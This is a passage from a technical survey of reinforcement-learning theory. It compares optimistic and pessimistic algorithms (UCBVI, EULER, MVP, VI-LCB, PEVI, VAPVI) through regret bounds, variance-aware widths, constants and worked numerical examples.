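Bernstein's inequality bounds the probability of any failure at a fixed count, whereas this inequality allows small failures at every count and gives a low bound on the probability of large ones over all counts together. With $\sigma^2 = 4$, $c = 10$ and $\delta = \sigma^2/B = 0.0004$, which matches the logarithm in the bonus, that probability is at most 9% for a shortfall of 1 or more and at most 4% for a shortfall of 2 or more.

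The induction for optimism must also change, because the learner's values may now lie slightly below the true ones. Zamir and colleagues show that a shortfall at the next step adds at most $1 + 1/(4H)$ times its average to the shortfall at the current step. Over $H$ steps, these factors multiply to less than 2. The shortfalls add up along the optimal policy's path in the true environment, like the widths in the pessimistic bound. That path doesn't depend on the data, so it is enough to bound the expected shortfall of each state-action pair separately, without a guarantee that holds for all pairs at once.

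The underestimates then add regret on the order of $KH^2/\sqrt B$, and the bonuses add regret on the order of $HSA\sqrt B + KH^2/\sqrt B$. A larger $B$ makes the bonuses larger, while a smaller $B$ makes underestimates more frequent. At $B = HK/(SA)$ the terms are equal, and in the running example each is 100,000, which is exactly $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$.

The variance inside the logarithm is also necessary. For a state-action pair with variance $q$, the logarithm shrinks over about the first $B/q$ visits. The sum of $\sqrt{q/n}$ over those visits is about $2\sqrt B$ for any $q$, because a larger variance makes the bonuses larger but shortens this period. If the logarithm contained only $B/n$, the period would last $B$ visits for every pair, and the regret bound would grow by a factor of $H$.

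The result holds for the expected regret, and the learner must know $K$ in advance. The bound also has a second term of order $H^3S^2A(\log K)^2$. Ignoring constants, the first term exceeds the second in the running example only after about 40 trillion episodes.

Domingues and colleagues prove that a learner needs on the order of $H^3SA\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to return a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal with probability $1-\delta$, so the factor $\ln(1/\delta)$ is unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues match this bound when $\varepsilon$ is small and $\delta$ is not extremely small. They run MORE-UCBVI about $\ln(1/\delta)$ times, pick one past policy at random from each run, test these candidates and return the one that performs best.

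### The offline rate still carries a logarithm

Li and colleagues' guarantee for VI-LCB requires a number of episodes proportional to $\ln(KH/\delta)$, while their lower bound has no logarithm. In the running example with $\delta = 0.01$, the logarithm is 18. Some dependence on $\delta$ is expected in any high-probability guarantee, but $KH$ contributes 14 of the 18.

Later work leaves this gap open. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and Chen and colleagues use the same qualification in November 2026. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), from the same month, gives the best known rate for ordinary offline learning in notation that omits logarithmic factors.

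The argument behind MORE-UCBVI doesn't carry over directly to pessimistic learners. If an optimistic learner's bonus is slightly too small, the resulting error adds up along the optimal policy's path, which is fixed. If a pessimistic learner's penalty is slightly too small, the learner overestimates its own policy, and the error adds up along that policy's path. Because the learner chose that policy using the same data, bounding the expected error of each state-action pair separately is no longer enough.

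### How large the constants are

The rates match only up to very large constants. In the discounted setting, Li and colleagues' proof uses a penalty constant of 144 and a sample size of $21{,}000 \times 144$, or about 3 million, times $SC^*\log(\cdot)/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$. Their lower bound has a constant of 1/25,088, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about 76 billion, not counting the logarithm.

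For episodes of $H$ steps, the penalty constant is 16 and the sample size has a factor of $12{,}800 \times 16$, or about 205,000. The constant in the lower bound is $1/2^{36}$, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about $10^{16}$. Li and colleagues describe these constants as conservative and chose them to simplify the proofs. The true minimax error lies somewhere between the two bounds.

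Interactive methods have the same problem. Drago and colleagues reduced the constant on UCBVI's leading term to $24e$, about 65, and noted that the original analysis had left out a factor of $e$. In the running example at $\delta = 0.01$, their leading term alone is about 1,900 per episode, although no policy can lose more than 10 per episode. That term drops below 10 after roughly 7 billion episodes.

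MORE-UCBVI needs much more data before its bonus is useful. Besides the constant of 64 in the formula above, its bonus has a second part for small counts,

$$\frac{4{,}096\,H^2S\ln(10HS^2AK^4)}{n},$$

and the algorithm uses the larger of the two. In the running example, this part alone stays above 10 until a single action has about 48 million visits in one state at one step. With only 100,000 episodes, no action gets that many. Every action value stays at its upper limit, and the algorithm has no reason to prefer one action over another. Zamir and colleagues didn't try to optimise the constants and expect that large improvements are possible.

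### Do Bernstein widths help in experiments?

In the gambler experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues varied the sample size from 54 to 22,026 and plotted the loss against sample size on logarithmic scales. The fitted slope was −0.502, close to the theoretical value of −0.5.

The experiment confirms that the error falls as one over the square root of the sample size, but Hoeffding widths give the same rate. The experiment kept the horizon at 100 steps and compared VI-LCB only with value iteration without a penalty, so it doesn't measure how much variance-based widths reduce the error.

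Drago and colleagues compared the two kinds of width in the experiments on small random problems described earlier. With the simple Hoeffding bonus, regret began to flatten only in the runs with a million episodes. Both versions of the Bernstein bonus kept regret far lower throughout.

The constants and logarithms in the bonuses explain much of this difference, apart from any effect of the variance. With ten steps and a million episodes, the logarithm $L$ in the bonuses is at least 22, so the simple bonus, $7HL/\sqrt N$, is at least $1{,}550/\sqrt N$. The original Bernstein bonus is about $95/\sqrt N$ for large $N$, even at the largest possible next-state variance, because $L$ is under the square root and the constants are smaller. A plain Hoeffding width with the same logarithm would be about $33/\sqrt N$, smaller than either. The experiment therefore shows that UCBVI's sharper bonus beats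 its simple one, but a Hoeffding bonus with tight constants might have done about as well as the sharper bonus.

The results for MVP support this reading. MVP also uses Bernstein widths, but with much larger constants, and on the random problems its regret began to flatten no earlier than that of UCBVI with the simple bonus. Drago and colleagues also tested it on RiverSwim with five states and ten steps, where, at the start, trying to swim upstream is only about 0.1 better than turning back. MVP's regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes throughout the experiment, while the regret of both Bernstein versions of UCBVI levelled off.

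The tighter Bernstein bonus cut the regret on RiverSwim by nearly half, although the leading term of the regret bound shrank by a factor of only 1.25. The bound's smaller terms, which the rates leave out, shrank by a factor of about 4.

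## Do the bounds shrink when the environment is less random?

The rates compared so far allow for a total variance per episode of order $H^2$, the most that the range of the rewards permits, but most environments have less. A Bernstein width narrows when the estimated variance is small, so the algorithm doesn't need the environment's variance as an input. The proofs must change to keep the actual variance instead of replacing it with its maximum. The leading term of the resulting bounds shrinks with the variance and vanishes in a deterministic environment. The lower-order terms don't shrink, and at moderate sample sizes they are often larger than the leading term.

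### The largest next-state variance

Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, proved such a bound for an optimistic algorithm called EULER. Let $\sigma_{\max}^2$ be the largest next-state variance of $V^*$ over all states, actions and steps, and let $G_{\max}$ be the largest total reward that an episode can bring. Their theorem assumes the same transition probabilities at every step. Replacing $S$ with $SH$ converts its leading term to

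$$\min\left\{H\sigma_{\max}\sqrt{SAK},\ \ G_{\max}\sqrt{HSAK}\right\}.$$

The learner doesn't need to know either quantity. With $G_{\max} = H$, the second expression is the worst-case rate $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$.

UCBVI's third bonus term, which makes up for an underestimated variance, stays at its maximum in the running example until a next state has more than 100 billion visits, so until then the bonus hardly reflects the variance. EULER instead computes both ends of the confidence interval, the optimistic and pessimistic values, and adds their root-mean-square difference, divided by $\sqrt N$, to the bonus. Since $V^*$ lies between the two, this covers any standard deviation that the optimistic values miss. In the one-coin environment, the difference starts at 10 and the missing standard deviation is 4.5. As the two sets of values approach each other, the correction shrinks, leaving the ordinary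 Bernstein width for $V^*$.

The largest variance is a crude summary because an environment may reach it at only one step. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, note that later work uses the largest expected total variance of any policy, $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$. The Cauchy-Schwarz calculation used earlier then gives a leading term of $\sigma_{\text{total}}\sqrt{HSAK}$. The table applies both versions to problems the size of the running example ($H = 10$, $S = 20$, $A = 5$, $K = 100{,}000$), in which every policy faces the coin flips described earlier. The worst-case rate is 1.0 per episode.

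| Environment | $\sigma_{\max}^2$ | $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ | EULER, loss per episode | With total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin at the start | 20.25 | 20.25 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| A new coin for each step | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Deterministic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EULER's bound for the single coin comes from the largest return, which is 9. The version with $\sigma_{\max}$ would give 1.4, worse than the worst-case rate.

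These are only the leading terms. When all steps share one transition model, as the theorem assumes, EULER's regret bound also contains $S^2AH^2 + S^{3/2}AH^{5/2}$, which is about 341,000 here, or 3.4 per episode. With a new coin for each step, the leading term exceeds this amount only after about 470 million episodes. Lower variance increases that number of episodes because it makes the leading term smaller.

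### Random transitions can still be easy

The bounds depend on how much the value of the next state varies, which can be small even if the next state itself is very unpredictable. Suppose the next state is a fresh random draw that depends on neither the current state nor the action. Two states at the same step then have the same expected reward after that step, so their values differ by at most one step's reward. The variance of the next state's value is therefore at most 1/4, however long the episode. The environment with a new coin for each step is an example. Zanette and Brunskill point out that such a problem is a contextual bandit, a series of separate one-step decisions, and that EULER's leading term matches the lower bound for contextual bandits even though the algorithm isn't given this structure.

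They also apply the bound to a chain of $N$ states, a standard hard case for exploration in which the learner must keep moving right for $N$ steps to earn a reward. The optimal values on this chain are all of order 1, and for large $K$ the bound is of order $\sqrt{NAK}$ instead of $\sqrt{N^3AK}$. In earlier work by Maillard and colleagues, the variance measure was often much smaller than the range of the values on common test problems, and it correlated with how hard those problems were to learn.

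### Gaps between actions

Regret also depends on how much better the best action is than the alternatives. The gap $\Delta_h(s,a) = V_h^*(s) - Q_h^*(s,a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. In the machine example, the smallest positive gap is 0.2, for running a worn machine on day 2 instead of repairing it.

With a Hoeffding width, an optimistic learner needs about $H^2/\Delta^2$ tries to rule out an inferior action. With a Bernstein width, it needs about $\sigma^2/\Delta^2 + H/\Delta$. For $H = 10$, a gap $\Delta$ of 0.2 and a variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.25, that is 2,500 tries with Hoeffding and 56 with Bernstein, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each try loses 0.2 units of reward, so the total loss from the action is 500 units with Hoeffding and about 11 with Bernstein. Both losses grow only logarithmically with $K$, so for large $K$ these bounds are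 far below those that grow as $\sqrt K$.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues proved a bound of this form for MVP. It allows different transitions at each step, requires that no episode's total reward exceed $H$, and requires at least one positive gap. Up to further logarithms, the regret is at most $\log K$ times

$$\sum_{\Delta_h(s,a)>0}\frac{\min\{H^2,\sigma_{\text{cond}}^2\}}{\Delta_h(s,a)} + \frac{Z\min\{H^2,\sigma_{\text{cond}}^2\}}{\Delta_{\min}} + SAH^4\max\{S,H\},$$

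where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest positive gap and $Z$ counts the combinations of state, step and optimal action.

The variance $\sigma_{\text{cond}}^2$ is the expected total variance of episodes that pass through a given state at a given step, maximized over states and steps. It can be much larger than $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$. Suppose the learner reaches a certain state once in 1,000 episodes, the next-state variance there is 25, and everything else is deterministic. Then $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is 0.025 and $\sigma_{\text{cond}}^2$ is 25. Over enough episodes the learner still has to find the best action in that state, which takes as many tries as it would in a common one. The paper's lower bound matches the sum over inferior actions up to logarithms, even when $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is close to zero, but it doesn't cover the other two terms.

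Ignoring logarithms, the bound's last term is 20 million in the running example, so the bound can be smaller than $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ only after about 4 billion episodes.

*Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xue and Zheng, October 2026) bounds the expected regret of UCB-Bernstein+, a Q-learning algorithm that stores no transition model. The theorem assumes known rewards, step-dependent transitions and a positive minimum gap. Its bound has $\sigma_h^2 + \beta^2$ in place of the variance $\sigma_h^2$ at each step, plus a term of order $H^6SA/\beta$. The algorithm does not use $\beta$, so the bound holds for whichever value makes it smallest. In a deterministic environment, the best choice gives a regret of order $H^{16/3}SA/\Delta_{\min}^{1/3}$, ignoring logarithms. Reducing the minimum gap to an eighth of its size then doubles the bound,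 whereas earlier Q-learning bounds would grow eightfold. For MVP, which stores a transition model, both sums in the bound are zero in a deterministic environment, so the bound does not depend on the gaps.

### Offline, the loss is mismatch times randomness

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, keep the variance separate for every state-action pair. Their algorithm is pessimistic value iteration with a Bernstein penalty. If $\sigma_h^*(s,a)$ is the standard deviation of $V_{h+1}^*$ at the next state, then, without constants and logarithms,

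$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sum_{h}\sum_{s,a} d_h^*(s,a)\,\frac{\sigma_h^*(s,a)}{\sqrt{K d_h^b(s,a)}} + \frac{H^3}{K d_{\min}}.$$

The denominator in the sum is the square root of the expected visit count. The theorem requires that, for some optimal policy, the data cover every pair the policy visits. It also requires $K$ to be at least of order $\ln(HSA/\delta)/d_{\min}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest positive frequency of any pair at any step in the data.

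Each term of the sum is the product of $d^*/\sqrt{d^b}$, which Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) call the distribution mismatch in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, and $\sigma^*$, which they call the environmental variation. A state-action pair adds little to the leading term if the data cover it well or if its outcome is nearly certain.

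The coefficient $C^*$ can't show this, because it is a maximum over pairs and ignores the variance. Suppose that at some step the optimal policy visits one pair in 90% of episodes and another in 10%, while the data visit them in 72% and 0.1%. Then $C^* = 100$ because of the rare pair. With 100,000 episodes, one of the two pairs has a next-state standard deviation of 3, and the other has a certain outcome:

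| Random pair | Sum over the path | Bound using $C^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| The rare one, with 100 visits | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| The common one, with 72,000 visits | 0.010 | 0.127 |

Poor coverage adds almost nothing to the leading term if it affects only a predictable part of the path, but it still affects the remainder. With $H = 10$ and $d_{\min} = 0.001$, the remainder is 10, the largest possible loss. In the first row, if the other steps add nothing, the leading term exceeds the remainder only after about 11 billion episodes.

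Yin and Wang also prove a lower bound for each individual problem. For every problem, there is an alternative problem such that no algorithm can do well on both. The unavoidable loss has the same form as the sum above but is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{H/d_{\min}}$, which they attribute to their proof technique. If the non-optimal actions in the running example's data are spread evenly, $d_{\min}$ is 0.0025 and this factor is 63.

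One version of the theorem needs no coverage condition. When the data miss part of the optimal path, its bound has an extra term for the reward that the optimal policy could earn after leaving the covered region. If the policy leaves at step 8 of 10 in 5% of episodes, this term is at most $0.05 \times 3 = 0.15$.

### The deterministic case

In a deterministic environment, every visit to a state-action pair at a given step leads to the same next state. The empirical model is therefore exact after one visit, and the estimated variance is zero whatever values the learner assigns to states. This removes the variance term from the confidence width, but the range term, of order $H/N$, remains.

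The range term stays because a learner that has seen the same outcome on all $N$ visits can't rule out another outcome whose probability is of order $1/N$.

For a pessimistic learner, the rest of the calculation is short. The estimation error is zero, so the loss is at most the sum of the penalties along the optimal path:

$$\sum_{h,s} d_h^*(s)\,\frac{H}{K d_h^*(s)/C^*} = \frac{H^2SC^*}{K}.$$

The visit probability cancels, and the error falls as $1/K$ instead of $1/\sqrt K$. An optimistic learner with MVP's bonus, which has no correction term, pays only for its range terms. As noted earlier, these add up to a regret of order $H^2SA$, so the loss per episode is of order $H^2SA/K$. In the running example, with $C^* = 1.25$:

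| Episodes | Interactive, worst case | Interactive, deterministic | Offline, worst case | Offline, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 400,000 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.006 |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00025 |

Four times as much data halves the worst-case loss and quarters the loss in a deterministic environment. If all episodes in a deterministic environment also start in the same state, the optimal policy visits only one state per step. The factor $S$ then disappears as well, and the offline loss at 100,000 episodes is about 0.001.

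Yin and Wang's penalty multiplies its range term by 14 and by a logarithm that equals 11.5 at $\delta = 0.01$, which raises the term from 0.025 to 4.0. The remainder in their general theorem is already 4 before constants and logarithms, because it depends on the rarest pair in the data, even if the optimal policy never uses that pair.

An agent built for deterministic environments would do much better. It would try every action once in each state, so its total regret would be of order $SAH$ if the transitions are the same at every step. Zanette and Brunskill prove a regret bound of order $SAH^2$ for EULER, up to logarithms. Offline, the deterministic agent could skip the penalty and avoid untried actions, because its estimates for the actions in the data are exact.

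If only $t$ of an environment's $H$ steps are random, only those steps contribute to the leading term of the offline bound. Yin and Wang mention robotics as an application with little randomness and Go as one with deterministic dynamics.

### When the total reward is at most 1

Some tasks give a reward only for reaching a goal, so the total reward is at most 1 however many steps the episode has. The variance of the return is then at most 1/4, and by the law of total variance, the expected sum of the next-state variances along a policy's path is also at most 1/4. As a result, $K$ replaces $KH^2$ in the regret calculation. If the transitions are the same at every step, there are only $SA$ state-action pairs to learn, and the leading term becomes $\sqrt{SAK}$, which is also the lower bound for contextual bandits, where episodes have a single step.

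Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the regret must grow with the horizon $H$ even under this condition. EULER's bound with $G_{\max} = 1$ contradicted this for the leading term but kept powers of $H$ in the lower-order terms. MVP removed those powers. Earlier proofs accumulate errors as they work backwards through the steps. Zhang and colleagues avoid this backward induction by relating the total variance of the learner's values to the corresponding sums for higher powers of those values.

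All three results in the table require nonnegative rewards that add up to at most 1 in every episode, and the same transition model at every step. The July 2026 result also assumes known rewards. The table omits logarithmic factors. The largest possible regret is $K$.

| Result | Regret bound | Lower-order part, $H = 10$ | Lower-order part, $H = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EULER | $\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2 + S^{3/2}AH^{5/2}$ | 341,000 | 16 billion |
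| MVP | $\sqrt{SAK} + S^2A$ | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| July 2026 | $\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3$ | 3.2 trillion | 3.2 trillion |

MVP's bound still contains $\log H$. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* traces it to two sources and removes both. One source is that an episode can visit the same state-action pair up to $H$ times, so the sum of $1/N$ over all visits grows with $\log H$. The new algorithm collects enough data on each pair early on that later counts exceed the early ones by a factor that doesn't depend on $H$. To collect this data, it plans for slightly fewer than $H$ steps and uses the last steps to explore when it meets a pair it hasn't learned yet. Shortening the planned episode by a fraction $1/m$ lowers the value by a fraction of at most about $2S/m$.

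The other source is that the widths must hold for $H$ different value functions, one per step. The optimal value of a state never rises as fewer steps remain. If the proof rounds all values down to multiples of $\epsilon$, each state's value can drop at most $1/\epsilon$ times, so there are at most $1 + S/\epsilon$ different rounded functions, however large $H$ is. With 20 states and the paper's choice of $\epsilon = 1/S^2$, the limit is 8,001 functions.

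Plain rounding can increase variance, though. If 0.4999 and 0.5001 are equally likely, rounding them to 0.4975 and 0.5 increases their variance about 156-fold. The proof therefore rounds only values far from the mean and treats the others separately. Over a whole episode, the values near the mean contribute a variance of order $\epsilon S$ at most, whatever the horizon.

In practice, MVP's bound is better unless the horizon is extremely long. For a horizon of a billion steps, $\ln H$ is only about 21, while the July 2026 bound falls below $K$ only after more than 3 trillion episodes in the running example.

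If the transitions differ from step to step, the leading term again grows by a factor of $\sqrt H$. Yin and Wang give the offline version of this rate, $\sqrt{H/(Kd_{\min})}$, for data that cover every reachable pair. They show by rescaling that the factor is necessary. A method without it would need about $1/(d_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$ episodes when the total reward is at most 1, and so $H^2/(d_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$ when the reward at each step is at most 1. This is less than the lower bound for the second setting, $H^3/(d_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$.

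It remains open whether the lower-order term $S^8A^3$ can shrink or disappear. If it can disappear, learning in an MDP with a single transition model is no harder, up to logarithms, than learning in a contextual bandit. A proof that some term of order $S^{1+\alpha}A$, with $\alpha > 0$, is unavoidable would show that learning in an MDP requires more data than in a contextual bandit at small sample sizes.

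## What replaces the visit count when there are too many states to count?

A visit count is useful only if the learner meets the same state many times. A robot that sees through a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so nearly all its counts are 0 or 1 and nearly all its intervals span the whole range. Such a learner must apply what it learned in one state to similar states, and it needs an interval width for state-action pairs it has never visited. Linear models have an exact formula for this width, with guarantees in both the offline and interactive settings, but neural networks have only approximations.

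### A width for linear models

In a linear MDP, a known function $\phi$ describes each state-action pair by $d$ numbers, called features, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features:

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_{h,i}(s').$$

The learner knows $\phi$ but not the $\mu_{h,i}$. Suppose the state is a machine's wear $w$, which can be any number between 0 and 1. If the machine runs today, its wear tomorrow is drawn from one distribution with probability $1-w$ and from another with probability $w$. The features of running it at wear $w$ are then $(1-w, w)$. There are infinitely many states, but running involves only two unknown distributions.

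For any value function $V$, the average next-state value is also linear in the features, so the learner only has to estimate $d$ coefficients per step. It finds them by regression on the observed next-state values, with a small term $\lambda$ that keeps the solution unique:

$$\hat w_h = \Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{k}\phi_k V_{h+1}(s'_k), \qquad \Lambda_h = \lambda I + \sum_k \phi_k\phi_k^\top.$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the feature vector of the pair visited in episode $k$. The width of the estimate is

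$$b_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the confidence level.

To recover the visit count, give every state-action pair its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Then $d = SA$, the matrix $\Lambda_h$ is diagonal with entries $N_h(s,a)+\lambda$, and the width is $\beta/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+\lambda}$. With other features, $1/(\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi)$ acts as an effective count. Suppose the records contain 100 runs of a new machine, four runs of a fully worn one and none in between. With $\lambda = 1$:

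| Wear | Runs on record | Effective count | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 101 | $0.10\,\beta$ |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | $0.10\,\beta$ |
| 0.5 | 0 | 19 | $0.23\,\beta$ |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | $0.45\,\beta$ |

The half-worn machine has never run, but its confidence interval is only half as wide as the fully worn machine's, because its value is the average of two coefficients and one of them is already well estimated.

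### Subtracting and adding the linear width

The linear version of PEVI subtracts this width from each estimated action value. Jin and colleagues prove that the width bounds the learner's errors when $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta$ is of order $dH$, up to a logarithmic factor. By their general theorem, the suboptimality is then at most twice the expected sum of these widths along the optimal policy's path. If the data cover the features on that path, the bound is of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$. With four features, ten steps and 100,000 episodes, this expression is about 2.5, regardless of the number of states.

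The interactive counterpart is LSVI-UCB, which Chi Jin and colleagues published in 2020. It adds the same width. Its regret bound requires a replacement for the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ over visits to each pair, which comes from the determinant of $\Lambda_h$:

1. An episode with features $\phi_k$ multiplies the determinant by $1 + x_k$, where $x_k = \phi_k^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_k$ is the squared width without $\beta$.
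2. The determinant starts at 1. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so after $K$ episodes it is at most $(1+K/d)^d$.
3. Taking logarithms, the sum of $\ln(1+x_k)$ is at most $d\ln(1+K/d)$. Each $x_k$ is between 0 and 1, so the sum of the $x_k$ is at most twice that.

The number of features $d$ replaces the number of state-action pairs $SA$. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the widths at one step add up to about $\beta\sqrt{dK}$, and the regret over $H$ steps is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$. Dividing by $K$ gives the same rate as PEVI's.

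One factor of $\sqrt d$ in $\beta$ covers the errors in all $d$ directions at once. The other is needed because the values are estimated from the same data. A value function of this form depends on a matrix with $d^2$ entries, so a union bound over all such functions adds a logarithm of order $d^2$. Jin and colleagues can remove the second factor by using a different group of episodes for each step. As with counts, this split widens the intervals by $\sqrt H$, so it helps only if $d$ is larger than $H$.

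### Weighting samples by their variance

The factor $H$ in $\beta$ is the range of the values, as in a Hoeffding width. Ordinary regression also gives every transition the same weight, although a transition whose next-state value varies widely is less informative than one whose outcome is nearly certain. Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, therefore divide each squared error by an estimate of its next-state variance. The matrix becomes

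$$\Lambda_h = \lambda I + \sum_k\frac{\phi_k\phi_k^\top}{\hat\sigma_h^2(s_k,a_k)}.$$

With one feature per state-action pair, the variance-weighted covariance matrix is diagonal with entries $N_h/\hat\sigma_h^2 + \lambda$. For small $\lambda$, the square root in the width is therefore about $\hat\sigma_h/\sqrt{N_h}$, the leading part of a Bernstein width.

Their algorithm, VAPVI, estimates the variance from a separate half of the data. In a linear MDP the averages of $V$ and of $V^2$ are both linear in the features, so two regressions give both averages, and the variance is the second minus the square of the first. The penalty is then of order

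$$\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi} + \frac{H^3\sqrt d}{K}.$$

The range $H$ now appears only in the second term. The regression error is at most $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$ times the length of the vector $\sum_k\phi_k\varepsilon_k/\hat\sigma_k^2$, measured with the matrix $\Lambda_h^{-1}$, where $\varepsilon_k$ is the difference between the observed next-state value and its true average. This length is a self-normalised sum, because the matrix that rescales the errors comes from the same data. With one feature per pair, its square has one term for each of the $d$ pairs, and dividing by the variance makes each term about 1, so the length is about $\sqrt d$. Without the weights, each term could be of order $H^2$, and the length would be about $H\sqrt d$. A Bernstein inequality for self-normalised sums extends this to arbitrary features, with the range in a lower-order term.

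The law of total variance then saves $\sqrt H$, as it does with counts, and the tighter handling of dependence saves $\sqrt d$. For data that cover the optimal path well:

| Loss per episode | Unweighted | Weighted | With $d=4$, $H=10$, $K=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, pessimistic | $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$ | $dH^{3/2}/\sqrt K$ | 2.5 → 0.4 |
| Interactive, optimistic | $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$ | $dH^{3/2}/\sqrt K$ | 2.5 → 0.4 |

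The offline guarantee also contains a remainder of $2H^4\sqrt d/K$, which adds another 0.4 in this example. Its conditions are stricter than PEVI's, because the data must vary in every direction of the feature space, even directions that the optimal policy never uses, and $K$ must exceed several thresholds. The leading term doesn't vanish in a deterministic environment, because the algorithm never lets the estimated variance fall below 1, although Yin and colleagues say that the loss falls as $1/K$ there.

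Applying these methods to a problem with few states shows what the generality costs. In the running example, with $H = 10$, $S = 20$, $A = 5$, $K = 100{,}000$ and $C^* = 1.25$, there are 100 features, one per pair. The leading terms, without constants and logarithms, are:

| Offline method | Leading term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PEVI with the linear width | $SA\sqrt{H^4SC^*/K}$ | 158 |
| VAPVI | $\sqrt{H^3S^2AC^*/K}$ | 5.0 |
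| VAPVI with a tighter penalty | $\sqrt{H^3SAC^*/K}$ | 1.1 |
| VI-LCB, which uses counts | $\sqrt{H^3SC^*/K}$ | 0.5 |

The tighter penalty requires nonnegative features. Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound for linear MDPs in general that nearly matches the penalty's leading term. However, the penalty's remainder is at least of order $d^2H^4/K$, which is 1,000 here.

For interactive learning, weighted regression reached the rate $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ in 2023 with LSVI-UCB++, by He and colleagues. This matches the lower bound up to logarithms, but the lower-order term was $d^7H^8$. That algorithm also kept every estimated variance above a constant, so its bound stayed the same in a deterministic environment. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026), from November, removes this limitation. Its regret bound is

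$$d\sqrt{H\min\{\text{Var}^*,\text{Var}^\pi\}} + d^5H^4,$$

where the two quantities are the next-state variances of the optimal values and of the learner's own policies' values, summed over the learner's actual path. In the worst case the leading term is $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, and in a deterministic environment it is zero.

The algorithm runs three regressions with the same weights to estimate an optimistic value, a pessimistic value and the square of the optimistic value. It adds the confidence width to the optimistic estimate, subtracts it from the pessimistic one, and chooses actions using the optimistic value. Like EULER, it uses the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values to correct the estimated variance, here through an allowance in the regression weights.

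The same allowance keeps $\beta$ at order $\sqrt d$. The proof separates the fixed part of each value estimate from the rest, as in the analysis of UCBVI, so only the rest needs a union bound. The logarithm in that bound is of order $d^3H$, but the weights make the variance of the rest smaller by the same factor.

With four features and ten steps, the term $d^5H^4$ is about 10 million, and the leading term exceeds it only after about 6.6 billion episodes. With the 2023 bound, the leading term becomes the larger one only after about $10^{20}$ episodes.

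### When a lower bound for every state is too cautious

Suppose a policy leads to room X or room Y with equal probability. The learner knows that one room is worth 10 and the other 0, but can't tell from the data which is which. Each room considered separately has a valid lower bound of 0, so pointwise pessimism gives the policy a value of 0. But the policy is worth 5 in either case. If another policy is certain to earn 3, a learner using pointwise pessimism chooses that one and earns 2 less on average.

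Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by applying pessimism only at the starting state. The learner begins with a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate value functions, such as all functions that a given model can represent. For each policy $\pi$ it then proceeds as follows, in a discounted MDP with $n$ recorded transitions:

1. For a candidate $f$, compute the average squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and the target $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$, where $f(s',\pi)$ is the value of the next state if the learner follows $\pi$.
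2. Subtract the smallest average that any function in $\mathcal F$ achieves for the same targets. This removes the part of the error that comes from random transitions, which is present even for the correct function.
3. Keep the candidates whose remaining error is below a threshold. The threshold is large enough that the true value function of $\pi$ almost certainly stays in.
4. Take the lowest value that any remaining candidate gives to the starting state.

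The learner returns the policy for which this lowest value is highest. In the example, both candidates give the first policy a value of 5, so the learner returns that policy.

This approach also needs weaker assumptions about the function class. The pointwise method subtracts a width from its estimate, and the result may fall outside $\mathcal F$. Jiang and Xie explain that the next regression is then reliable only if $\mathcal F$ contains the one-step update of every possible function. If $\mathcal F$ is the class of linear functions of some features, this condition holds only in a linear MDP. Xie and colleagues only require $\mathcal F$ to contain the updates of its own functions under the policies considered.

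The guaranteed bound on the loss falls as $1/\sqrt n$ and depends on the logarithm of the number of functions and policies instead of the number of states. With a million of each and $\delta = 0.01$, that logarithm is about 32. The coverage coefficient compares average squared errors under the policy and under the data, so it can be small even when the policy visits different states from those in the data, provided that no function in $\mathcal F$ distinguishes between them. For linear functions with few actions, the method needs $d$ times fewer samples than PEVI.

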